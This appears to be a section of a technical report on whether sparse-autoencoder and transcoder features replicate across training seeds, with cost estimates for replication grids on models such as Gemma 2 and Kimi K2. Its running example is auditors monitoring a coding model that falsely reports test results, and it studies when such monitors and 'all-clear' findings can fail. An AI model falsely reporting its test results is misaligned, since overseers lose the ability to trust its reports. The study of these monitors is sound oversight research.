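If the features that appear in only some training runs do very little, many conclusions could hold without them. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by masking features in their GPT-2 SAEs. They picked *N* stable features at random, set their strengths to zero, and had the SAE rebuild the activations. Then they did the same with 4*N* unstable features, using more because unstable features activate less often. They made ten random draws for each *N*. They measured how much of the variance the SAE still explained, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when they replaced its real activations with the rebuilt ones.

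Masking a large number of unstable features barely changed the explained variance and made prediction only modestly worse. Masking a quarter as many stable features did much more damage on both measures. Stable features activate about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, but masking four times as many unstable features more than compensated for that difference.

A second experiment supports this. The researchers pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built new SAEs from the pool. The SAE built from the features most likely to reappear recovered nearly all of an ordinary SAE's accuracy after brief tuning. The one built from the least likely features did worse than a randomly initialized SAE given the same tuning. But some features in the first SAE drifted towards less reproducible directions during tuning, so those directions seem somewhat useful for reconstruction.

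Changing the seed is therefore fairly unlikely to overturn a claim about what a layer mostly does. These results are much weaker evidence that claims about rare behaviour would hold up, because both measures average over ordinary web text. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the prediction loss on each of those tokens by 1. The average loss would rise by 0.00001, too little to show in the masking results even if the feature mattered a great deal on those tokens. If a small number of unstable features were important, drawing features at random would also hide them. And the experiment left out the 38% of features that were neither stable nor unstable.

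### Can other features stand in for a missing one?

The claim that a model represents a concept is weaker than the claim that it has one particular feature, so it should survive retraining more often, as with the plane that holds the days of the week. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, broad groups of related features may also vary less than single features.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* comes closest to testing whether one run's features can replace another's. It removes each feature in a matched pair separately in image models and compares how the model's output changes. The pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. A second feature with exactly the same effect at half the strength would barely pass.

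| Model and layer | Features in the SAE | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 57% |

Every pair that passed had a cosine above 0.7 for both its encoder and its decoder directions, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above that threshold still failed. Two features can have nearly the same decoder direction yet activate on different parts of an image. The layer 6 SAEs used about 552 active features per token, which is hardly sparse, so 12% may be lower than a better SAE would give.

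For features without a good match, the test also included a replacement made from a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, fitted to imitate the missing one. This should often have worked if the second run had merely divided the same information differently, but it almost never did. The three settings had 2,048, 1,222 and 544 pairs with poor matches, and the fitted replacement passed for at most 11 pairs in any setting.

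This result suggests that a vanished feature may not still be present in some other form, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. The replacement had to reproduce one feature's precise effect. Showing that the model represents false reporting only requires finding some reliable trace of it, which a simple classifier trained on the activations might do without any SAE. No one seems to have repeated the test on a language model.

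### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a small part of a model that is supposed to account for one behaviour. Many methods of finding circuits need no decomposition tool because they treat the model's own attention heads and MLPs as nodes. They score the connections (edges) between these nodes and keep the highest-scoring ones. One widely used method, EAP-IG, compares the model's answers to a prompt and an altered version, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", and uses gradients to estimate how much each edge contributes to the difference.

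EAP-IG has no training seed, so its results show how much circuit claims vary without the randomness of a trained tool. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied it to GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three simple language tasks. They redrew the set of prompts 100 times, sampling with replacement, and compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56, compared with about 0.80 when they used fresh prompts from the same generator or paraphrased ones.

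Changing the method's settings could make a much larger difference. One task asks the model to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. For the instruction-tuned Llama, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges on this task, which shared three of their 35 distinct edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, giving a different answer from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. Either circuit would support the claim that its edges are enough to produce most of the behaviour, but not that it is the only such circuit.

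Some of the variation comes from the method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, note that EAP-IG gives equal weight to every step between the altered prompt and the original, even if an activation moves a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. They instead weight each step by how far the activation moves. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, the resulting circuits agreed with one another at least as well as those from EAP-IG, and often better.

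Even with better estimation, circuits still depend on the prompt's wording. When Wu and colleagues computed a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject–verb agreement task, GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because they averaged over many prompts before selecting edges and did not paraphrase this task. If the model uses different routes for different templates, averaging over templates mixes those routes together. For the coding model, a circuit found with one wording of the request might therefore explain little about false reports made in response to another.

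An attribution graph describes a model's computation on a single prompt. Its nodes are transcoder features instead of the model's own components, so retraining the transcoder with a new seed can change the nodes themselves. No one appears to have published the same graph rebuilt with several seeds. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues report that several groups have reimplemented the method on small open models and reproduced many of the original findings. This is good evidence that the method can find sensible mechanisms in more than one model, but weaker evidence for any particular graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the groups changed the model as well as the transcoder.

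They also describe an error that retraining would probably repeat. Other research suggests that language models place numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of inputs. The transcoder's loss rewards preserving information but not geometry, whatever the seed.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests a new tool on a mechanism already described in GPT-2. Earlier researchers had found MLP neurons that respond to the starting year in the "war lasted" sentence by suppressing earlier years and promoting later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 and built a graph for the year 1711. The most influential features did promote large numbers, but several hardly depended on the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the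 war had begun in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. The results supported the broad conclusion that GPT-2 has components that favour later years, but not the earlier account of how single units make the comparison. Goodfire used only one transcoder for this, so it's unclear which differences would change with a new seed.

Switching the type of transcoder may be a harder test than switching the seed. A cross-layer transcoder can use fewer active features by having an early feature write directly to a late layer, skipping a middle step that the model does perform. A transcoder that covers one layer at a time can't skip the step this way, so a middle step that appears with both types is less likely to be an artefact of the tool.

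### Detection, steering and benchmark scores

Practical claims are in some ways the safest. If auditors have shown that adding a certain vector to the residual stream halves the rate of false reports, that result holds whatever the next SAE contains. The same is true of a detector tested on fresh transcripts. Retraining the SAE with a new seed could overturn the explanation of why the vector works. It could also show that the auditors were lucky to find such a good feature, which matters if they need to train a new SAE after every model update and expect to find an equally good feature each time.

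No one appears to have published how much a detector's accuracy or the effect of steering varies when researchers retrain the tool and look for the same concept again. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* comes closest, but it compares two training methods instead of several seeds. On Pythia 70M, a penalty on large weights raised the share of active features that reappeared under different seeds from less than 2% to about 35%. A language model judged steering with randomly chosen features successful 13.0% of the time with the penalty and 6.3% without it.

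These rates cover only the features for which an automatic method could produce a valid description. In the SAE with the penalty, 115 of 300 features had none, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate to 8%. The penalty also removed about 90% of the features, and the researchers think this pruning may explain much of the improvement. It is therefore hard to tell whether reproducibility itself makes features steer better.

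More is known about benchmark scores. SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, includes tests like sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can recognise a concept from a few features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, each with three seeds, and found that only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. For the other 27, the differences between variants were not clearly larger than would be expected by chance, given the variation between seeds and between checkpoints of the same run.

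On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant won with each of the three seeds. That is fewer than chance would produce, since three random picks from four variants all differ 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of 34 scores. Still, a researcher who trains each variant once and reports that one is better may be reporting an effect of the seed. The variants here were deliberately similar, and when Chanin compared SAEs with larger differences in design, the scores agreed much better on the ranking.

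The test can add noise of its own. Chanin scored one fixed SAE five times, changing only the random choices made during testing, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as different. For sparse probing with one feature, that gap was 0.035, compared with a typical score of 0.722. For a test called targeted probe perturbation, with 50 features removed, it was 0.083, compared with a score of 0.094, so a single result from that test is almost meaningless.

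Gerasimov and colleagues also built an SAE from the most reproducible features. It scored 0.673 on sparse probing with one feature, compared with 0.656 for an ordinary SAE. That difference is well within the 0.035 gap Chanin measured, though on a different SAE. Replacing a large part of the dictionary thus seems to have left probing accuracy about the same. On automatic interpretability, the new SAE scored 0.032 higher, twice the gap Chanin gives for that test.

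### When a search finds nothing

Negative findings need separate treatment, because a feature missing from one dictionary may be in the next. Paulo and Belrose's Supreme Court feature is one example. They also describe a feature for definite articles and similar words in legal and formal text. Its description predicted its activity with 91% accuracy, but its assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.27 to it and responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

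The 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B means that about 92,000 features in the second run had no counterpart in the first. Many of these probably respond to spelling, and some may describe material that the first SAE covered in another way. But an auditor who has only the first SAE can't tell what share of the 92,000 would have been relevant. Reappearance probabilities don't help, because researchers can estimate them only for features that at least one run has found.

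A positive finding may still be correct even if it doesn't recur in a new run. But when a conclusion rests on a search that found nothing, a single relevant feature in a new run can be enough to overturn it, if the feature holds up on inspection. Another empty search adds only a little confidence to the conclusion.

Many searches can all find nothing for the same reason. If the text used to collect activations contains no false test reports, no seed is likely to produce a feature for them. The dictionary may be too narrow for a rare concept, or the concept may lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Auditors also search by description, so they can overlook a feature that is present but badly labelled. No one appears to have counted how often retraining would reverse a published finding of no problem.

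### What replication could do to one safety claim

In the coding model example, with invented numbers, the auditors' feature flags 90 of 100 false test reports in transcripts they had set aside, and no honest reports. Removing the feature lowers the rate of false reports from 20% to 8%. The feature never activates in 10,000 everyday transcripts. The auditors conclude that the model represents false reporting, that they can monitor for it, and that it didn't occur in the everyday transcripts. They then train three more SAEs with new seeds.

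| Result in the new runs | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|
| Every run has a close match that flags the same transcripts, and removing it has the same effect | The feature is unlikely to be an accident of one seed. All the runs could still be tracking something else, such as a stock phrase that appears in false reports. |
| There is no close match, but a few narrower features together flag the same transcripts | The claim that one feature stands for false reporting fails. The model may well still represent it, and the monitor still works. |
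| There is a match by direction, but it flags different transcripts | The label needs another look, since the direction alone doesn't identify false reports. The original detector keeps its test results. |
| No feature or combination of features flags the false reports | The original direction still catches 90%, but there is little reason to call it a natural unit of the model, or to expect to find it again after the next update. |
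| A new feature flags the 10 false reports that the original missed | The auditors can improve the monitor by adding it. The all-clear no longer holds until they have searched the everyday transcripts again. |

More than one of these could happen at once. For example, the original feature could have a close match in every run, while one run also contains the new feature from the last row, which activates in 40 of the everyday transcripts. The auditors would then have to read all 40. If any of them contains a false report, the all-clear was wrong, even though the feature it was based on had a close match in every run.

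## What does one training run cost?

Training the auditors' three extra SAEs might cost anywhere from a few dollars to several hundred thousand dollars, depending mainly on the size of the studied model, the width of the dictionary and the amount of text. A few short formulas give a rough estimate.

### Harvesting, storage and training

Researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 989 trillion a second at the precision usual for training. Real programs never reach that peak, so estimates commonly assume half of it, which makes an H100-hour about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

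The first step is activation harvesting. For each token, the studied model multiplies each parameter it uses by some number and adds the result to a running total, which is two FLOPs per parameter:

harvesting FLOPs = 2 × N × T

T is the number of tokens and N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses on a given token. In many large models this is a small part of the total. The formula ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers, which is minor for short texts. Harvesting from every layer takes no more FLOPs than harvesting from the last one, since the model computes all the layers on the way, but there is more data to move and store:

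storage in bytes = T × d × b, for each layer

Here *d* is the activation width, or the number of numbers in one activation, and *b* is the bytes per number, usually two. Researchers can avoid storing activations by computing them during training, but then they must rerun the studied model whenever they want the same activations again.

Training the tool takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, two to compute the output and four to work out how each parameter should change. An SAE of width *m* has *d* × *m* numbers in its encoder and as many in its decoder, so the total is:

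SAE training FLOPs = 6 × 2dm × T = 12 × d × m × T

This is the cost of dense training, which does every multiplication even though nearly all the feature strengths are zero. According to Gao and colleagues, custom code that skips the zeros can in theory cut this cost by up to five-sixths.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, using activations of 768 numbers. Training one on a billion tokens takes 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or about five minutes on an H100. Harvesting the activations takes another eight minutes. Training all 96 from a single harvest would take about eight H100-hours, which helps explain why the most thorough study of seeds used such a small model.

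In this example, running the studied model takes more compute than training the SAE. According to the two formulas, this is true whenever the SAE has fewer than N / 6d features. For Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2.6 billion parameters and activations of 2,304 numbers, the limit is about 188,000 features. The comparison matters for replication because a run with a second seed can reuse stored activations but has to repeat the training.

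### Why a cross-layer transcoder costs more

Every CLT feature has one encoder direction, but it needs a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. In a model with L layers, a feature at layer 1 writes to all L of them, a feature at layer 2 writes to L − 1, and a feature at the last layer writes only to that one. If every layer has the same number of features, the average is:

(1 + 2 + … + L) / L = (L + 1) / 2

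So a CLT has about half as many decoder directions per feature as the model has layers. Adding the encoder direction and multiplying by six FLOPs per parameter gives, for F features in total:

CLT training FLOPs = 6 × F × d × (L + 3)/2 × T

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs 14.5 directions on average, compared with two in a single-layer transcoder. With the same number of features, the CLT costs about seven times as much to train. But Ameisen and colleagues found that it needs far fewer features to perform equally well, so at equal cost it did at least as well as single-layer transcoders on their measures.

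The tools can be much larger than the models they are used to study. A CLT with two million features for Gemma 2 2B would have about 67 billion parameters, about 26 times as many as Gemma. At two bytes each, the parameters would take up 134 gigabytes, which is too much for a single H100. Training would need even more memory because it stores extra numbers for each parameter.

### How close the formulas come

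Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published two compute estimates for CLTs, which we can use to check the formula. For a CLT on Gemma 2 2B with two million features and a billion training tokens, they give 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 210 H100-hours, and the formula gives 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. For a CLT on Gemma 2 9B (42 layers, activations of 3,584 numbers) with five million features and three billion tokens, they give 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 3,844 H100-hours, and the formula gives 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The formula's results are both about 5% too high, which is close enough for budgeting.

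Harvesting adds only about 1% to either total. But these two figures are estimates that assume the chips run at half their peak speed, so they confirm the number of operations but not the number of hours. The useful evidence for hours comes from timed runs.

| Work | Formula, at half of peak speed | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| CLT for Gemma 2 2B | 223 H100-hours | 210 (estimate) |
| CLT for Gemma 2 9B | 4,030 H100-hours | 3,844 (estimate) |
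| CLT for Llama 3.2 1B | 20 H100-hours | 136 (measured) |
| SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with harvesting | 5 H100-hours | about 12 (measured) |
| Harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking | 107 H100-hours | about 480 GPU-hours (measured) |

The Llama run comes from Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs. They trained 65,536 features for each of the model's 16 layers on 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on eight H100s. That is nearly seven times as long as the formula gives, so the chips did useful arithmetic at roughly 8% of their peak speed. One likely reason is the time spent sending data between chips. Ameisen and colleagues warn that, for the same amount of arithmetic, a CLT has to send more data than single-layer transcoders do, by a factor equal to the number of layers. A laboratory with engineers working on this full time would probably do better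 than a new open-source library, but 50% of peak speed looks optimistic for most other people.

The SAE is one of Chanin's, with 32,768 features, trained on 1.5 billion tokens. A shorter run on 300 million tokens, a fifth as many, took about three hours, a quarter as long. The formula's estimate of five hours is based on every token passing through all of Gemma. Chanin took activations from around the middle of the model, so each pass could have stopped there. In that case the formula would give about three hours, and the real run took four times as long.

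Other published times vary even more. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) trained one SAE on Qwen3-1.7B and another on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both used the same 80 gigabytes of text and had 64 times as many features as there are numbers in an activation. The first took 116 A100-hours (the A100 is an older chip with about a third of the H100's peak speed). The second took 352 A100-hours, although its model and dictionary are slightly smaller. The difference probably comes from how the work was divided, since the second run used eight chips and the first used four.

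At the other extreme, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 30 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in about 17 hours with two A800s, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market. That is an average of 1.1 chip-hours per SAE, with each SAE trained on about 500 million tokens. Running that many tokens through Gemma would take more than 1.1 chip-hours even at the chip's peak speed, so the SAEs probably shared their activations. On Gemma 2 9B, the average was four chip-hours per SAE.

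### Harvesting from a trillion-parameter model

The best public figures for a very large model come from Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which describes harvesting activations from Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them on each token.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted activations from one layer for three billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, its example of a naive speed, this would have taken nearly a year. Its engineers instead modified SGLang, a program for serving large models to many users at once. They had the model read existing text rather than generate new text, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but generates them one at a time. They also copied the activations to a spare area of the chip's memory, then moved them off the chip in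 the background so the model could keep running.

Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten machines needed about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same machines would have taken close to a week. Even so, if the GPUs were H100s or H200s, which have the same peak speed, they did useful arithmetic at only about 11% of that speed. A budget for harvesting from a model of this kind should therefore allow four or five times the hours that the formula gives at half of peak speed.

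The storage formula gives a closer estimate. Each of Kimi's activations has 7,168 numbers, so three billion activations at two bytes per number take 43 terabytes. Goodfire compressed them to about 33 terabytes.

A CLT needs much more storage for the same text because it uses every layer. For the run on Llama 3.2 1B, which has only a billion parameters, the formula gives about 20 terabytes if one activation is stored per layer. A CLT needs both the input and output of each layer's MLP, which doubles the figure to about 40 terabytes. Draye and colleagues report about 20 terabytes before compression and 4 after it. Their uncompressed figure is about half what the formula gives for a CLT.

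### The price of an H100-hour

The market price for renting an H100 was $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The price depends on how it is measured. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

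Large cloud companies charge more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prices from $1.49 an hour at Vast.ai, a marketplace for spare capacity, to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure. Amazon charged $5.97 an hour for blocks of time booked in advance.

Newer chips don't necessarily make the work cheaper. Nvidia's B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, 3.2 times as much as an H100, but its peak speed is only about 2.3 times as high. The B200 also has more memory, which could justify the higher price when a tool is too large for a few H100s.

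The direction of prices is unclear. H100 rentals rose 2.1% in the last full week of November, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of Nvidia chips at about the same time. At a round $3 an hour, the runs already described would cost:

| Run | Cost at $3 per H100-hour |
|---|---|
| SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 32,768 features | $36 |
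| CLT for Llama 3.2 1B | about $400 |
| CLT for Gemma 2 2B | $630 |
| Harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking | about $1,400 |
| CLT for Gemma 2 9B | about $11,500 |

The two Gemma CLTs would cost several times more at the efficiency Draye and colleagues achieved. The Kimi harvest would cost about $3,300 on H200s, which rented for $6.88 an hour in late November.

Small SAEs are even cheaper. Training six of them for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 features and 200 million training tokens, cost about $1 in total, including harvesting the activations. The formulas give $2.60 at $3 an hour, or about $1.75 if the harvest stops halfway through the model, so $1 is plausible on cheaper chips. At that price, a researcher with a small budget can afford dozens of seeds.

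### The largest published runs

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published what their largest tools cost to train, but they have published enough for a rough estimate. Each estimate requires a guess about the model being studied.

Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't said how wide GPT-4's activations are. With the 12,288 of its predecessor, GPT-3, dense training would take:

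12 × 12,288 × 16 million × 40 billion ≈ 9.4 × 10²² FLOPs

The training run would take an estimated 52,000 H100-hours, or $157,000 at $3 an hour. The team's code skipped most multiplications by zero, so the real cost was probably well below this. The estimate excludes harvesting the activations, which adds about 4,400 H100-hours for every 100 billion active parameters if the GPUs run at half of peak speed. Storing all the activations would take nearly a petabyte (1,000 terabytes).

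An SAE of that size would have about 390 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues split theirs into 512 parts on different chips, and they say a naive program could have been ten times slower.

Ameisen and colleagues trained Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had 30 million features, on about 16 billion tokens. That is six times the features and 5.3 times the tokens used in the estimate for Gemma 2 9B. If Haiku had the same number of layers and the same activation width as Gemma 2 9B, the run would have cost 32 times as much, or about 123,000 H100-hours ($370,000). A deeper or wider model would cost more, roughly in proportion to the number of layers multiplied by the width.

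### Wider dictionaries also need more text

In the training formula, doubling the width doubles the cost. In practice it does more than that, because a wider dictionary also needs more tokens. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many widths until the loss stopped improving, and found that the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for GPT-2. With the GPT-4 exponent, the training cost grows as:

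width × width⁰·⁶⁵ = width¹·⁶⁵

An SAE twice as wide needs about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much training compute. One ten times as wide needs 4.5 times the tokens and 45 times the compute. The compute needed to collect activations grows only with the number of tokens, so for wide SAEs, training takes more compute than collecting the activations.

Gao and colleagues describe the fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, and point out that the rule can't hold forever. If the number of tokens keeps growing more slowly than the number of features, the number of tokens per feature eventually falls close to zero. They also had too little compute to train the 16-million-feature SAE until its loss stopped improving, so even 40 billion tokens was too few.

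For replication, the rule may allow runs that are too short, because the loss can seem to level off before features from different seeds match. Someone who stops at that point could mistake undertrained features for unstable ones.

A new width can also need new settings. Gao and colleagues found that the highest learning rate that still works is inversely proportional to the square root of the width. Ameisen and colleagues had to raise the sparsity penalty for larger Haiku CLTs to stop the number of active features from growing. Trial runs to find these settings add to the cost, although a run with a new seed at the same width and layer can reuse the old settings.

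### Labelling the features

A new dictionary comes without labels, so researchers usually have a language model write them from passages that activate each feature. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives the cost per feature as:

input price × (instruction tokens + example tokens) + output price × description tokens

The paper that proposed this formula estimated that labelling all the features in one set of GPT-2 SAEs would cost $65 with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and $1,088, about 17 times as much, with the larger GPT-4o.

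Checking feature descriptions can cost more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to describe 540 features from 40 example passages each. Writing the descriptions cost about $5 and scoring them cost another $45, or about 9 cents per feature in total.

A more elaborate method lets the labelling model test and revise its own descriptions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that this took 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature. With GPT-4o-mini it cost $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as a single call. The paper projects a cost of less than $0.13 per feature with frontier models.

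Much stronger models now cost about the same. In September 2026, according to *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.22 per million input tokens and $1.32 per million output tokens on Amazon's cloud, and GPT-5.6 Terra cost ten times as much. If a label takes 3,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, and scoring it costs nine times as much as generating it, as it did with GPT-4.1, then each scored label would cost about $0.008 with Luna and $0.08 with Terra.

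| Features | Labels only, Luna | Labels only, Terra | Labels and scores, Luna | Labels and scores, Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.79 | $7.90 | $7.90 | $79 |
| 1 million | $790 | $7,900 | $7,900 | $79,000 |
| 16 million | $12,700 | $127,000 | $127,000 | $1.27 million |

These figures would rise if the labelling model reasoned at length before answering, because providers charge for reasoning as output. Even without that reasoning, using Terra to label and score every feature of an SAE as large as the one for GPT-4 would cost about eight times the estimated $157,000 for training the SAE.

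Few replications need all those labels. To check whether one known feature has reappeared, the auditors can compare its direction with those in the new dictionary, which doesn't require a language model, and then read the passages that activate the closest matches. An audit that found no concerning features costs more to repeat, because a concerning feature could be anywhere in the new dictionary. If the auditors search by description, they have to pay to label every feature that might matter, and pay again for each new seed.

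## What would a full replication grid cost on a frontier model?

A grid of five seeds, three widths and 61 layers requires 915 training runs. It would cost much less than 915 times the cost of one project, because the runs can share the most awkward step, extracting the activations from the studied model.

### Costs paid once and costs paid for every run

Every seed and every width can train on the same harvest, and one pass through the model covers all its layers. The compute for a grid of SAEs is:

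grid cost = harvest + seeds × layers × (cost of one run at each width, added up)

Trial runs for a new width are also a one-off cost. Each new run adds the cost of its own training and of any labels its features need. Comparing it with the other runs takes almost no compute. Calculating every cosine similarity between two million-feature dictionaries, at the activation width used in the example below, takes about half a minute on one H100.

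Runs can also share disk reads. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained its public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Training a single SAE for Gemma 2 9B took more than a gibibyte of activations per second to keep the chips busy, so the team set up servers that read each batch from disk once and passed it to many training jobs. Five runs with different seeds could use the same setup. However, the jobs ran at different speeds, so they didn't all see the same data in the same order, and a researcher who wants to change only the starting weights would have to prevent that.

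### A worked example: Kimi K2

Kimi K2 is a convenient test case because Moonshot AI has published its specifications and Goodfire has timed a real harvest from a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's figures come from *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Activation width | 7,168 |
| Layers | 61 |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 15.5 trillion |
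| Tokens harvested for the SAEs | 3 billion |
| SAE widths | 262,144, 1,048,576 and 4,194,304 |
| Seeds | 5 |
| Place in each layer | residual stream |
| Harvest | 480 GPU-hours, counted as H100-hours |
| Training speed | half of an H100's peak, or 1.78 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs an hour |
| Price | $3 per H100-hour |

For one SAE with a million features on one layer, the training formula gives:

12 × 7,168 × 1,048,576 × 3 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs ≈ 152 H100-hours

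The first SAE takes 632 hours, including the harvest. Four more seeds add 608 hours, so five seeds take 1,240 hours in total, about twice as many as one seed.

That ratio understates the relative cost of extra seeds because it combines a measured harvest time with a theoretical training time. Goodfire's chips ran at about 11% of their peak speed during the harvest, while the formula assumes 50% for training. If both steps ran at the same fraction of peak, five seeds would cost 3.3 times as much as one.

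If the grid covers all 61 layers, training takes far more compute than harvesting the activations. Training five seeds on each layer takes 305 runs and about 46,400 H100-hours, while the harvest in principle still takes 480. In practice the harvest might be slower, because at Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens a second, each eight-GPU machine would produce about 12 gigabytes of activations a second instead of 0.2, and the disks might not keep up. But even if the harvest took ten times as long, it would use only about a tenth as many H100-hours as the training.

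| Grid | Runs | H100-hours, with harvest | Cost | Share of pretraining FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE, a million features, one layer | 1 | 632 | $1,900 | 0.02% |
| Five seeds | 5 | 1,240 | $3,700 | 0.05% |
| Five seeds, all 61 layers | 305 | 46,800 | $141,000 | 2.7% |
| The same, with all three widths | 915 | 244,000 | $732,000 | 14% |
| The same, with more tokens for wider SAEs | 915 | 509,000 | $1.5 million | 30% |

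The last column compares the grid with training Kimi K2 itself. Pretraining takes about six FLOPs per active parameter per token, the same as training an SAE:

6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

At half of peak speed, that is 1.7 million H100-hours, or about $5.1 million. The estimate excludes Moonshot's spending on experiments, failed runs and later training.

The last row of the table uses the rule that Gao and colleagues fitted on GPT-4, in which the number of tokens an SAE needs grows as its width to the power 0.65. If an SAE with a million features still needs 3 billion tokens, the narrowest SAEs need 1.2 billion and the widest 7.4 billion. The total roughly doubles, because the savings on the narrow SAEs are tiny and the extra cost of the wide ones is large.

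Anthropic's results support this. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for the combination of features and training steps that gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. But the best number of steps also grew, so quadrupling the width without adding tokens would probably leave the widest SAEs undertrained.

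Labeling every feature could cost more than all of the training, though few replications would need to do so. The 915 dictionaries would contain about 1.7 billion features. Unscored labels from GPT-5.6 Luna would cost $790 per million features, or $1.3 million for all of them, and scoring the labels would bring the total to about $13 million.

### Is it worth keeping the activations?

Storing 3 billion activations from every layer takes 2.6 petabytes at two bytes per number, or 2.0 petabytes with the compression that Goodfire achieved. Large cloud companies charge very roughly $20 per terabyte per month. At that price, storing the compressed activations would cost $40,000 a month, while harvesting them costs only $1,440 in GPU time.

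Lieberum and colleagues concluded the opposite. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. Google runs its own storage, and they say the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. They also say that knowing all the settings in advance favours generating activations during training. A replication grid fits that case fairly well, but hundreds of training jobs would have to run at the same time so that they could all use each batch as the model produced it.

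A renter could compromise by working through about ten layers at a time. Six harvests would take at most 2,900 GPU-hours ($8,600), a little over 1% of the full grid's compute, and the disks would never hold more than about 370 terabytes.

### Which input moves the total most?

Each row below changes one thing about the 915-run grid and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | H100-hours | Compared with 244,000 |
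|---|---|---|
| One layer instead of 61 | 4,500 | 55 times less |
| Code that skips all the zeros, at its theoretical best | 41,000 | 6 times less |
| No SAEs with 4 million features | 58,000 | 4 times less |
| Two seeds instead of five | 98,000 | 2.5 times less |
| A harvest ten times slower | 248,000 | 2% more |
| Training four times slower than the formula | 974,000 | 4 times more |
| An extra width of 16 million features | 986,000 | 4 times more |
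| As many tokens as Gemma Scope used | 1.27 million | 5 times more |

The number of layers affects the cost most, because there are 61 of them. Researchers usually know which layer a finding came from, so they can check most claims about a single feature by retraining the tools on that layer alone. Checking a claim about how a computation develops through the model might require retraining them on other layers too.

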